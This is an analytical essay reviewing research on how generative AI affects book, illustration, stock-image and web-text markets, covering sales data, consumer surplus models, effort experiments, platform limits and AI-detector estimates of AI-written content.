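In January, Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by "a quarter to a half". They had not yet used an AI detector, so they treated every difference between the two periods as an effect of AI. With the same number of books in both periods, readers would have been 13 per cent worse off, because the later books were less popular on average. The whole gain therefore came from the larger number of books. The second row comes from *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that circulates the paper. The summary gives the same 13 per cent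 loss but much smaller gains from volume, and doesn't explain why they are smaller.

The May revision narrows the question to how much readers would lose if the AI books disappeared and everything else stayed. The estimated loss is much smaller, probably because the January simulation added human-written books as well as AI ones. To simulate a market with three times as many releases, Reimers and Waldfogel drew books at random from everything published in 2023–25. About 60 per cent of those were human-written, including most of the bestsellers, so the simulated market had about 1.8 times as many human-written books as the real market of 2020–22.

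The detector later showed that the number of human-written books had barely increased. The shares in the May revision imply about 1.45 million of them in 2025, compared with 1.29 million new books of all kinds in 2022. Nearly all the growth came from AI books, which have far fewer readers. In 2025, AI books more than doubled the number of new titles but added only 7 per cent to consumer surplus.

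Even that 7 per cent rests on a model that cannot produce a loss. In its simplest form, consumer surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + e^δ₁ + e^δ₂ + e^δ₃ + …),

where each δ is the appeal of one book. Every additional book adds a positive term, so removing the AI books always makes readers worse off, at least slightly. The time people spend sorting through search results does not appear in the formula. Nor does disappointment. Someone who buys a travel guide without realising that nobody visited the place counts as having gained from it, just like someone who enjoyed a novel. Lower star ratings suggest that some of these purchases were regretted, though they also warn the next buyer.

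The size of the gain depends on how easily readers can substitute one book for another. If books are close substitutes, a new one mostly takes readers from the others and adds little to anyone's choice. Reimers and Waldfogel's preferred estimate of substitutability gives the 7.2 per cent gain for 2025. A higher value gives 3.2 per cent, and a lower one gives 9.8 per cent.

Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) argues from the reader's side that a wider choice of middling books is a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the bad ones. The blogger reads a lot of mysteries, many of middling quality, and thinks AI could probably have improved some of them. The argument seems right for mysteries, since a reader can abandon a bad one after a chapter. It is less convincing for books of medical advice, where the sample may read well and the mistakes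 may come later in the book.

### What AI-written novels sell

Chakrabarty and colleagues had the sales data that the other study lacked. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily figures for about 500,000 ebooks, which account for at least 95 per cent of the copies sold on Amazon. They excluded self-published novels that had sold almost no copies, then drew a random sample of 14,419 romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They obtained the full text of each novel by asking the author, borrowing it from a library or buying it, and ran every chapter through a detector from the same company that Reimers and Waldfogel used.

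A novel has "light" AI text if the detector flagged up to 25 per cent of its text, and "substantial" AI text if it flagged more. Sales and revenue figures cover pre-orders and roughly the first three months after release.

| | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

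Novels with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as novels with none. Light use of AI made little difference to sales. The pattern holds if the 25 per cent cutoff is moved anywhere between 10 and 50 per cent, though the exact figures change.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' AI share of 20 per cent is lower than the share in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, where AI books made up over half of the 2025 releases. But the 20 per cent is an average over more than three years, and it excludes unsold books and the non-fiction categories where AI is most common, such as travel.

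The most successful of these novels earned 643,000 dollars in a year from 80,431 copies, and each of the top 15 earned at least 220,000 dollars, before Amazon's commission. They were exceptions, since books with substantial AI text made up only 10 per cent of the best-selling twentieth of the sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much the best-selling novels overlapped with existing books. They counted phrases of five or more words that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 45 per cent of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 38 per cent in the top 50 without any, and 19 per cent in prize-winning literary fiction. This overlap does not prove that a model copied from any particular book.

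Of the 824 authors whom the researchers could follow after their first novel with substantial AI text, 311 published more books per month than before. The increase was more common among the 385 who released further AI novels, 287 of whom published more per month.

Novels with substantial AI text grew from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, matching their share of titles. But the table shows that they still sell much less than other novels of the same age. Their share of sales in any recent quarter is helped by their age, because they are newer on average and books sell best soon after release.

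### Do they reduce what other books earn?

Chakrabarty and colleagues call their main finding dilution, meaning that the number of books grows faster than the money and attention available for them, so each book earns less on average. The number of novels with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold.

These multiples are poor evidence of dilution because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in it was new in the first quarter, but later quarters also include older books. Suppose 100 novels come out each quarter, and each earns 100 dollars in its first quarter and 20 dollars in every later one. Total revenue is 10,000 dollars from 100 novels in the first quarter and 34,000 dollars from 1,300 novels in the thirteenth. The number of books has grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold, so revenue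 per book has fallen from 100 dollars to 26, although nothing about the market has changed.

Comparing new books with new books is a better test, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did this too, using each novel's revenue from pre-orders and its first three months on sale. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between the novels of 2023 and those of 2025. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, which suggests that the overall decline wasn't just the result of many weak AI books pulling the average down.

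The exception was fantasy and horror, where novels without AI text earned 35 per cent more in 2025 than in 2023. AI reached that genre latest and least, as one would expect if AI books caused the losses elsewhere. But it is only one genre, and fantasy may have been growing more popular for other reasons. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, even though AI books were already multiplying. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that their comparisons show only associations.

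The decline might be even steeper than it looks. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to start using AI. When such authors leave the group of novels without AI text, the average for those who remain should rise, but it fell.

The effect also seems stronger where readers pay by subscription. Kindle Unlimited lets people read as many of the included books as they like for about 12 dollars a month, so trying an unknown author costs them nothing extra. Novels without AI text lead those with substantial AI text in sales share, but the lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where most books are in Kindle Unlimited than in genres where the fewest are.

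Other writers' losses must come mainly from AI books that people chose to read. A book that nobody buys takes no sales from anyone, so the author with 456 titles and 37 ratings can hardly have taken many sales from other writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that AI reshaped the market through volume alone, "without competing on quality at all". Volume matters because it gives producers more chances of a hit, as in the entry model. Unsold books could also do harm by pushing others down in search results, but neither group of researchers could see where Amazon had placed a book in its results or recommendations.

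So the same books can benefit readers and take income from authors. The more easily an AI romance can replace a human one, the more sales it takes from human authors and the less it adds to readers' choice. If AI caused the fall in revenue per book, that suggests genre novels are close substitutes and the gain to their readers is towards the lower end of Reimers and Waldfogel's range.

The loss to authors may also matter in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI models on copyrighted books, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that market dilution could decide whether such training is lawful, but the plaintiffs offered no good evidence of dilution. A court may give readers' gains less weight than an economist would.

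### Are the newer AI books better?

Language models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, and AI books appeared to improve too. In the eight small categories where Reimers and Waldfogel could follow individual authors, AI books received 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books in 2023, 84 per cent fewer in 2024 and 78 per cent fewer in 2025. In their larger sample, AI books became more popular while the popularity of human-written books stayed level.

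But a better model is only one possible reason. AI users in 2023 may have been mostly beginners and people chasing quick money, with more capable writers joining later. AI appeared in more than 40 per cent of the books by authors who started after 2022, but in only about 10 per cent of those by established authors, and least often in those by the most successful.

Reimers and Waldfogel separated the two explanations by comparing each author's AI books with the same author's other books. This makes most of the gap disappear:

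| AI books' shortfall in ratings | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all other books | 89% | 84% | 78% |
| Compared with the same author's other books | 35% | 30% | 29% |

Differences between authors who use AI and those who don't therefore account for 60 to 65 per cent of the gap. The rest may be due to the AI text itself, or to authors using AI for the books they care about least.

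The shortfall in the bottom row shrinks a little, and Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this to better technology, but the evidence is thin. The change from 35 to 29 per cent is smaller than the margin of error in either figure. When they also account for how many AI books an author has already made, the shortfall is 35 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, with no clear trend. Most of the visible improvement in AI books therefore seems to come from better authors starting to use the tools.

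This comparison also leaves out the people whom AI has changed most, because someone who has published only AI books has no other books to compare them with. A newcomer who could not have finished a novel in 2022 and now sells a few hundred copies has clearly benefited from AI, and perhaps from a better model, but does not contribute to the bottom row.

Sales don't settle the question either. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, novels without AI text have had a shrinking lead since 2023, but largely because they now earn less. Both studies also end before the strongest models of late 2026, but they show that good books did not replace low-effort ones from 2023 to 2025. The number of AI books roughly quadrupled, from about 400,000 a year to 1.6 million. A growing minority found readers, but most still had very few.

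### Two titles a week

Amazon first reacted in September 2023, when it began requiring authors to tell it about AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they had edited the result heavily. They need not mention AI that only helped them brainstorm or improve their own text. Amazon doesn't share this information with shoppers, so the rule doesn't help them choose. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), from a company that sells AI writing software, compared the live page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording throughout.

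In the same month, Amazon lowered its limit on new titles to three a day per author, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. Amazon said at the time that it had not seen a spike in publishing. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the limit became ten a week in 2025 and has been two a week in each format since 21 September 2026. An author can still release the same two books as ebook, paperback and hardback.

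The maximum number of titles per year has fallen from nearly 1,100 to 520 and now to 104. Bill Johns will have to cut his output by four fifths. The limit changes nothing for almost everyone else, because 104 books a year is far more than any person could write and more than most AI users publish. Each book also costs as little to make as before. A beginner who generates one poor novel a month is unaffected, and many such beginners can fill a shop as easily as a few prolific producers.

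One advantage of a tight limit over a fee is that it gives someone with ten generated manuscripts a reason to pick the best two, which means reading them. It also doesn't hinder honest authors unless they have a large backlist to upload. It is not yet known whether the limit has slowed the growth in titles, because both studies' data end before it took effect.

Kobo, a smaller rival, takes on the work of checking books that Amazon would leave to its customers. Kobo's chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, says the company rejects 45 per cent of the titles people try to upload, partly so that his staff have more time for human authors.

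## Images: an experiment with illustrators and a stock-image market

Reimers and Waldfogel's data on books could not show whether authors put less work into a book when they used AI. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) recorded illustrators working with and without an image generator, which showed how long they worked and how good the picture was at each stage.

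### One picture by hand, one with AI

The 219 participants, recruited in China, had trained in art or worked in it full-time. The paper calls them professional illustrators, but their average age was 23 and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design. Each participant made two illustrations in one day, based on short passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes per illustration.

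Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, Chen and colleagues gave 168 randomly chosen people access to Tiamat, a Chinese-language image generator comparable to Midjourney or DALL-E, and half an hour of instruction. The other 51 worked without AI again, to show how much people improve or tire between pictures. About a fifth of those offered Tiamat did not use it.

Participants received 100 yuan, and the eight best pictures in each round won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. Twelve experts scored the pictures from 0 to 100 without knowing who had made them or whether AI was used, and at least five experts scored each one. They also scored snapshots taken every 15 minutes from the recordings, but because of technical problems, only 146 people had usable recordings.

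Pictures made with Tiamat reached an average of 53 points within 15 minutes, while pictures made by hand took an hour to reach that level. By 60 minutes, another 15 minutes of work no longer measurably improved the Tiamat pictures, whereas those made by hand kept getting better for about two hours. Among people who worked for the full 150 minutes, the AI pictures were no longer measurably better than the handmade ones.

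Tiamat gave people a large head start, and they used much of it to finish early. Access to it cut the average working time by 24 minutes. Most people had worked on their first picture until the time ran out, but many finished the second after about an hour. The final pictures improved by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, which could be due to chance.

People seem to have applied the same standard for when to stop with AI as without it, although the word "motivation" in the paper's title suggests that they cared less about their work. With or without AI, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop if a picture had gained ten points less in the previous 15 minutes, and AI users reached the stage of smaller gains sooner.

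Chen and colleagues also found that 36 per cent of the illustrators scored lower with AI access than without, and that most of these had spent less time. They conclude that for these people the loss of motivation outweighed the benefit of the tool. But a person's second picture may score lower than their first by chance, and in the control group the correlation between the two scores was only 0.43. If the tool had made no difference and people had neither improved nor tired, about half would have scored lower the second time. AI also reduced the share of poor pictures and increased the share of good ones. AI pictures that took longer were no better on average. The experiment is strong evidence that people stop sooner with AI, but weak evidence that anyone delivered worse work as a result.

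### When a better tool lowers quality

Stopping sooner can still lower quality in principle, and an invented example shows when. An illustrator earns 5 dollars for each point of quality and values her time at 40 dollars an hour, so she keeps working as long as the next hour will add at least 8 points. The table gives the quality of her picture after each hour, by hand and with three tools.

| Hours worked | By hand | Quick first draft | Excellent first draft | Quick draft and help with finishing |
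|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 69 | 84 | 69 |
| 3 | 65 | 74 | 87 | 78 |
| 4 | 75 | 78 | 89 | 87 |
| 5 | 81 | 82 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 84 | 84 | 91 | 92 |
| She delivers | 75, after 4 hours | 69, after 2 hours | 80, after 1 hour | 87, after 4 hours |

At any point in the first five hours, the illustrator's picture is better with the quick-draft tool than it would be by hand, yet she delivers a quality of 69 instead of 75. She could get from 65 to 75 in an hour by hand, but getting from 69 to 75 with the tool takes longer than that, so she stops at 69. A better tool lowers the quality people choose if another hour of work with it adds too little to be worth it once they are near their old standard.

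The other two tools raise quality. One produces a first draft better than anything she used to deliver, so her work improves even though she stops there. The other also speeds up finishing. Chen and colleagues call the flattening "a mathematical inevitability" if the time needed to reach excellence stays fixed, but a tool that helps with finishing shortens that time.

A more demanding client can also reverse the result. At 12 dollars a point, another hour is worth working if it adds just over 3 points. The illustrator then works five hours with or without the quick-draft tool, and scores 82 with it and 81 by hand. A client who refuses anything below 80 has the same effect. The prizes in the experiment were a weaker incentive, because someone who didn't expect to finish in the top eight had little to gain from another half-hour.

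Buyers pay more for some kinds of excellence, though not necessarily the kind that AI provides. HKU Bulletin's *Artists’ Dilemma* (2026) describes a study by Yulin Fang and colleagues of 415,906 digital paintings on a trading platform. Artists who used AI chose more inventive subjects, but their work fetched no higher prices. The artist's reputation and a radically new visual style did raise prices, but AI had not helped artists achieve such a style.

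### Tools that draw out more effort, or less checking

In a model by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a better tool always leads to better work. They assume that after x units of effort, quality on a scale from zero to one is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

where θ is the tool's capability and s the user's skill. The next unit of effort adds θs(1 − Q), so at any given quality, a more capable tool makes further effort more productive. If each unit of effort costs k, people stop at Q = 1 − k/(θs), and doubling the tool's capability halves the remaining distance to perfection. This resembles the tool that helps with finishing.

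Jahani and colleagues also ran an experiment in December 2023 in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a given picture, with a bonus for the best fifth. Those using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 per cent longer than those using the older DALL-E 2, and their pictures came closer to the target. About half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers gave DALL-E 3 the shorter prompts written for the older model. So people put more effort into using a better tool when they had an exact target and the tool could follow detailed instructions. But everyone had to make at least ten attempts, so nobody could use the better model to finish early.

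An illustrator can see at a glance whether a picture is any good, but in other work checking takes much of the effort, and a better tool can lead people to do less of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how carefully to check the result. Suppose the system gets 65 of 100 jobs right and checking lets the worker repair 21 of the 35 errors, which makes 86 correct jobs. A new version gets 80 right, and checking would repair 12 of the remaining 20. If the worker thinks checking all 100 jobs is worth the effort only when it repairs more than 15, the worker stops checking with the new version, and the number of correct jobs falls from 86 to 80.

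The worker has acted rationally. The loss falls on the employer, who suffers more from each error than the worker does, just as the burden of an unread report falls on the colleague who receives it.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) reach a similar result in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* for a tool that sometimes fails. The more the tool accomplishes when it works, the less people do themselves, so less gets done when it fails. Average output can therefore drop if the tool improves but still fails as often. In their model, a fully reliable tool causes no such loss unless people also lose skill from lack of practice. These results are theoretical, and it is unknown how often real workplaces meet the model's conditions.

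### A stock-image market that more than doubled

The quick-draft tool also leaves the hypothetical illustrator with two spare hours. If she uses them to make a second picture and can sell it on the same terms, she earns 690 dollars in four hours, up from 375. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study had no second picture to sell, but people who sell stock images can upload as many as the platform accepts.

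Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, journalists and bloggers license. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest marketplaces, which they do not name. Its customers pay a subscription, and every image costs the same. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. It continued to forbid AI images of real brands.

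That exception provided a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market and compared ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", with brand names, such as "Starbucks". The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of AI. The data covered 1,841 search terms, 3.3 million images and 62,000 artists. The abstract of a revised version, Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives somewhat different estimates:

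| Estimated effect of allowing AI images | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images made without AI that sold | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's regression coefficients into percentages. The paper's introduction instead presents the unconverted coefficients as percentages, giving growth of 78 per cent in images and 39 per cent in sales. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) repeats these figures.

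Customers bought some of the new images, but sales grew more slowly than supply. Sales per new image fell by about a third on the 2025 figures and by about a quarter on the revised ones. Sales of images made without AI fell more than the number of those images did, which suggests that customers were choosing AI images instead. Some artists had cut back before that happened, and production fell by 11 per cent in the six months after the announcement.

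The number of new images grew most in small markets for unusual subjects, rising by about 160 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in larger markets. Buyers who need pictures of obscure subjects may have gained most, because few photographers would have thought such a shoot worth arranging.

Human artists also lost attention on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art where viewing is free. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) examined what happened there after Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. A month later, AI accounted for 22 per cent of new illustrations but only 4 per cent of comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. The number of posts by illustrators who did not use AI fell by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists, and each illustration attracted fewer bookmarks. The drop was larger among artists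 who drew characters popular with AI users. The artists most exposed to AI started drawing characters from a wider range of series and avoided the subjects AI users favoured.

### Better and more varied images?

Goldberg and Lam found that both the quality and the variety of images rose. To measure quality, they trained a program on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell, then used it to score the new ones. In the 2025 version of the paper, the average score of new images rose by only 0.45 points from 49.4, or about 1 per cent. The revised abstract reports a 10 per cent rise, using new measures. In both versions, images made without AI improved too, probably because weaker artists had left. A program trained only on older images may also fail to detect faults that were rare before AI, such as a hand with six fingers.

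The evidence on variety has become less favourable. Goldberg and Lam measured variety by converting each image into a list of numbers representing its content, so that similar images had similar numbers. In 2025 they concluded that AI images were unlike the existing ones and therefore added variety. But their charts of individual markets already showed many AI images clustered together, away from the existing ones, and the revised abstract describes AI production as "heavily concentrated", which may limit its value to buyers. Artists working without AI had moved into niches.

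Zhou, Lee and Gu, in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, found a similar mixed result on an online art platform. Artists who used AI initially produced more novel works than comparable artists who didn't, because they produced more work overall, but a smaller share of it was novel.

### Why the market looks better than the experiment

The experiment followed the same people from one picture to the next, but the sellers in the market changed. Suppose the illustrator in the earlier example, whose pictures score 75, has one competitor, whose pictures score 50. The average is 62.5. With the quick-draft tool, she sells two pictures that score 69. Her competitor stops selling, and a newcomer who cannot draw sells one picture that scores 60. The average rises to 66, even though the only skilled artist's pictures, still the best on sale, are worse than before.

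Newcomers probably matter a great deal. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists on Pixiv took up AI, so most AI pictures there must have come from other people. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Tiamat seemed to help the weakest artists most, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

The two studies also measured quality differently. In Chen and colleagues' study, experts scored how well someone had illustrated a passage from a novel. The market study used likely sales at a fixed price. Because an artist there earned no more per licence for an outstanding picture than for an adequate one, it made sense to use a head start to make more pictures.

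Average quality rose only slightly in both studies, at least on the 2025 figures. The illustrators kept the time they saved as free time, while the market received more than twice as many images.

### The queue for moderation

Staff at the marketplace also reviewed every submission and rejected poor or repetitive images, so customers never saw the worst ones. Their workload grew with the number of uploads. Goldberg and Lam quote a seller who claimed on a forum that the platform had hired "many, many moderators" and that AI made up 85 to 90 per cent of the million items it added each week. Other sellers advised inspecting AI images for flaws at two or three times their normal size before submitting them, a check people are tempted to skip when they can produce a first draft quickly.

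Almost half of all images on Adobe Stock were AI-generated by May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), which draws on an analysis by Robert Kneschke. He wrote that new images used to appear within a few days but now sometimes took over two months. Many photographers also noticed more rejections, often on the grounds that the collection already contained similar pictures. Contributors who had never used AI therefore faced the same delays as those whose AI images had caused them. By early 2026 Adobe had set weekly submission limits and capped how many items each contributor could have waiting for review.

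### Older tools and newer ones

All these results come from tools that are now old. The Pixiv study covers the first months of NovelAI's generator in 2022 and 2023. The data in Goldberg and Lam's 2025 study run into 2024, when sellers were using tools such as Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Adobe's Firefly. Chen and colleagues tested Tiamat in August and September 2024. Only Jahani and colleagues compared an older generator with a newer one.

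In the experiment, AI users got stuck adjusting details, so a generator that can change one sleeve without redrawing the whole figure could make further work worthwhile. Like the finishing tool in the example, it would then raise the quality people choose to deliver. A generator whose first draft already matches two and a half hours of work by hand would also raise quality, but its users would have even less reason to spend time on each picture. An illustrator who used to submit one picture every four hours could then submit four in that time, and moderators would have to review them all.

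## How much new web text is written by AI

Nobody has a direct count of how much web text comes from AI. The stock-image marketplace required sellers to label AI pictures and had moderators look at every upload, but most websites have neither labels nor moderators. Researchers instead estimate the amount by running a sample of pages through an AI detector, as Reimers and Waldfogel did with books.

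A detector is a model trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to recognize which patterns of word choice and sentence structure are more common in each. It gives any new text a score, and texts above a chosen cut-off count as AI-written. Because the score depends only on style, the detector flags some human writing (false positives) and misses some AI writing.

### One page in ten, or one in three

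Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 web snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies publicly accessible pages about once a month. Open Pangram, a freely available detector from the company Pangram, scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign that AI had written or substantially edited the text.

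In July 2026, 9.6 per cent of pages reached that score, according to The National (2026). But many pages in the sample were older than ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35 per cent.

That second figure is based on far fewer pages, because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's description of its methods. A snapshot of 10,000 therefore contains at most about 1,500 dated pages. Dated pages are probably more often blog posts and news stories than shop pages or forum threads, so the share among all pages made since ChatGPT's release could be quite different.

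The share also depends on the type of site. Businesses mostly use .com addresses, many non-profits use .org, American universities use .edu, and American government bodies use .gov.

| Pages with signs of AI writing | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| First half of 2025 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
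| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last .gov figure represents about five pages out of 669, so the apparent fall since 2025 means little.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), a team led from Imperial College London, sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph of each. By the first half of 2025, about 35 per cent of newly published websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew also found 35 per cent for new pages, using a different archive, but the two results are not fully independent. Both teams used Pangram detectors, and Pew chose its cut-off so that the free model would agree with the commercial one. Any mistake common to Pangram's models would therefore affect both results.

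Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest estimate, 50 per cent. Graphite, a marketing agency, averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 web pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between Graphite's and Pew's estimates to the choice of pages. Graphite included only articles and listicles of at least 100 words, whereas Pew also included homepages, forums and category pages, which people have less reason to generate with AI.

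### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Suppose p is the true share of AI-written pages, and sensitivity is the share of those pages that the detector catches. The detector flags the AI pages it catches plus the human pages it gets wrong:

measured share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

Solving for p gives

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

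If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human pages and catches 90 per cent of AI pages, a measured AI share of 35 per cent implies a true share of (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is still about 35 per cent. A measured share of 9.6 per cent implies a true share of (0.096 − 0.05) / 0.85, or only about 5 per cent.

The lower figure shrinks because human pages far outnumber AI pages. If 54 of 1,000 pages are AI-written, this detector catches 49 of them and wrongly flags 47 of the 946 human pages, so about half of the 96 flagged pages are false alarms. If AI wrote about a third of the pages, the detector has fewer human pages to wrongly flag and more AI pages to miss, and the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

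Pew's detector was probably better than this. It flagged about 1 per cent of pages in snapshots from 2021 and 2022, when very little of the web can have been AI-written, so its false-positive rate is unlikely to have been as high as 5 per cent. If the rate was 1 per cent and the sensitivity was the same, correcting the measured share of 9.6 per cent gives 9.7 per cent. Even this small error matters for university sites, though, because the share of their pages flagged before ChatGPT was already about half the 2026 share.

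Independent testing also suggests that good detectors make few mistakes. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors and found that Pangram's false-positive and false-negative rates were both close to zero. Pangram puts its own false-positive rate at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*.

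In Graphite's sample, however, Pangram flagged 1.8 per cent of the articles dated before ChatGPT's release, more than a hundred times the company's rate. Graphite treats all of these as false positives. But Graphite apparently took the articles from a March 2026 snapshot, so some site owners may have rewritten old articles with AI and kept the original date. Pew's results fit that explanation, since Pangram's commercial model flagged very few pages in snapshots taken before ChatGPT's release.

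A detector's result for a single page is less reliable than its estimate of the total number of AI-written pages. When Pew ran 62,370 pages through both Pangram models, the results matched for 96 per cent. Most of those matches must have been pages that neither model flagged, and a 4 per cent mismatch is large when the detector flags no more than 10 per cent of pages.

### LinkedIn and other feeds

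Common Crawl cannot copy posts that require a login, so the main figures for social media come from companies that sell AI detectors. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero each offer a browser extension that marks AI posts as people scroll, and both have published totals from their users' feeds. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports GPTZero's results from 43 million posts. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports Pangram's results from about one million posts of more than 50 words. The Decoder reproduces Pangram's breakdown by length.

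| Share flagged as AI | GPTZero, July–October 2026 | Pangram, April–June 2026, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Facebook | 25% | – | – |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 3% | 13% |
| YouTube | about 5% | – | – |
| Medium | – | 28% | 31% |
| Substack | – | 12% | 10% |

LinkedIn ranks first in every column. Spero finds it surprising that people are most willing to let AI write for them where they use their real names and meet professional contacts. The submission rule makes this less surprising, because a polished post may help someone's career and LinkedIn itself offered a button for writing one with AI.

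Averages across platforms are much less informative. Pangram's was 13.8 per cent, but a third of the posts and 62 per cent of those flagged came from LinkedIn, so users who spent less time there would have produced a much lower average. On Reddit, replies made up 72 per cent of the items, and people had written 98 per cent of them.

The people who install these extensions are not typical users either. Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who dislike AI posts block the accounts that publish them. The figures could instead be too high if people install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text. Both companies also gain customers when the problem looks serious.

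An older estimate was higher than either company's. Originality.ai, another detection company, classified 54 per cent of longer LinkedIn posts as likely AI-generated in late 2024, according to eWeek's *Study Reveals Over 50% of LinkedIn Posts Now Machine-Generated*. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that LinkedIn has since become less AI-written, which is hard to believe. In a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, Originality.ai's detector wrongly flagged 4 per cent of human passages. Correcting for that lowers the 54 per cent only to about 52, even if the detector missed no AI-generated posts. An earlier version of the detector may have made more mistakes. The sample was also small, with 8,795 posts spread over almost seven years, or about a hundred a month.

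### Has the share stopped rising?

The share of new articles written by AI has apparently levelled off. In Graphite's sample, it reached 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years. It then stayed near 50 per cent for five quarters, up to March 2026.

The AI-written share of social media posts may have levelled off later. GPTZero flagged about 30 per cent of LinkedIn posts as AI-written in March 2026 and 42 per cent in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that GPTZero's average across five platforms has stayed between 18 and 19 per cent since July. The average was 10 per cent in February, but it covered only LinkedIn, X and Reddit at that time, so part of the increase comes from the change of platforms.

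The share of all pages that Pew attributes to AI is still rising, which is compatible with a plateau in AI's share of new pages. If a tenth of all pages, chosen at random, are replaced each year, and AI writes 35 per cent of the replacements every year, AI's share of the whole web will be 3.5 per cent after one year, 6.7 after two and 9.5 after three. The number of new AI pages may also be growing even if their share is not, but none of these studies measured how many pages are published in total.

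Graphite suspects that publishers stopped expanding because AI articles do badly in search results. Detectors could also be missing more AI text than they used to. Epoch AI tested three detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading models at the time. When the models received only a brief request, such as for a short story about a lost dog, no detector missed more than two of the 297 passages. When the models had to imitate an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent. They did worst on scientific writing, where they missed about a quarter of the imitations.

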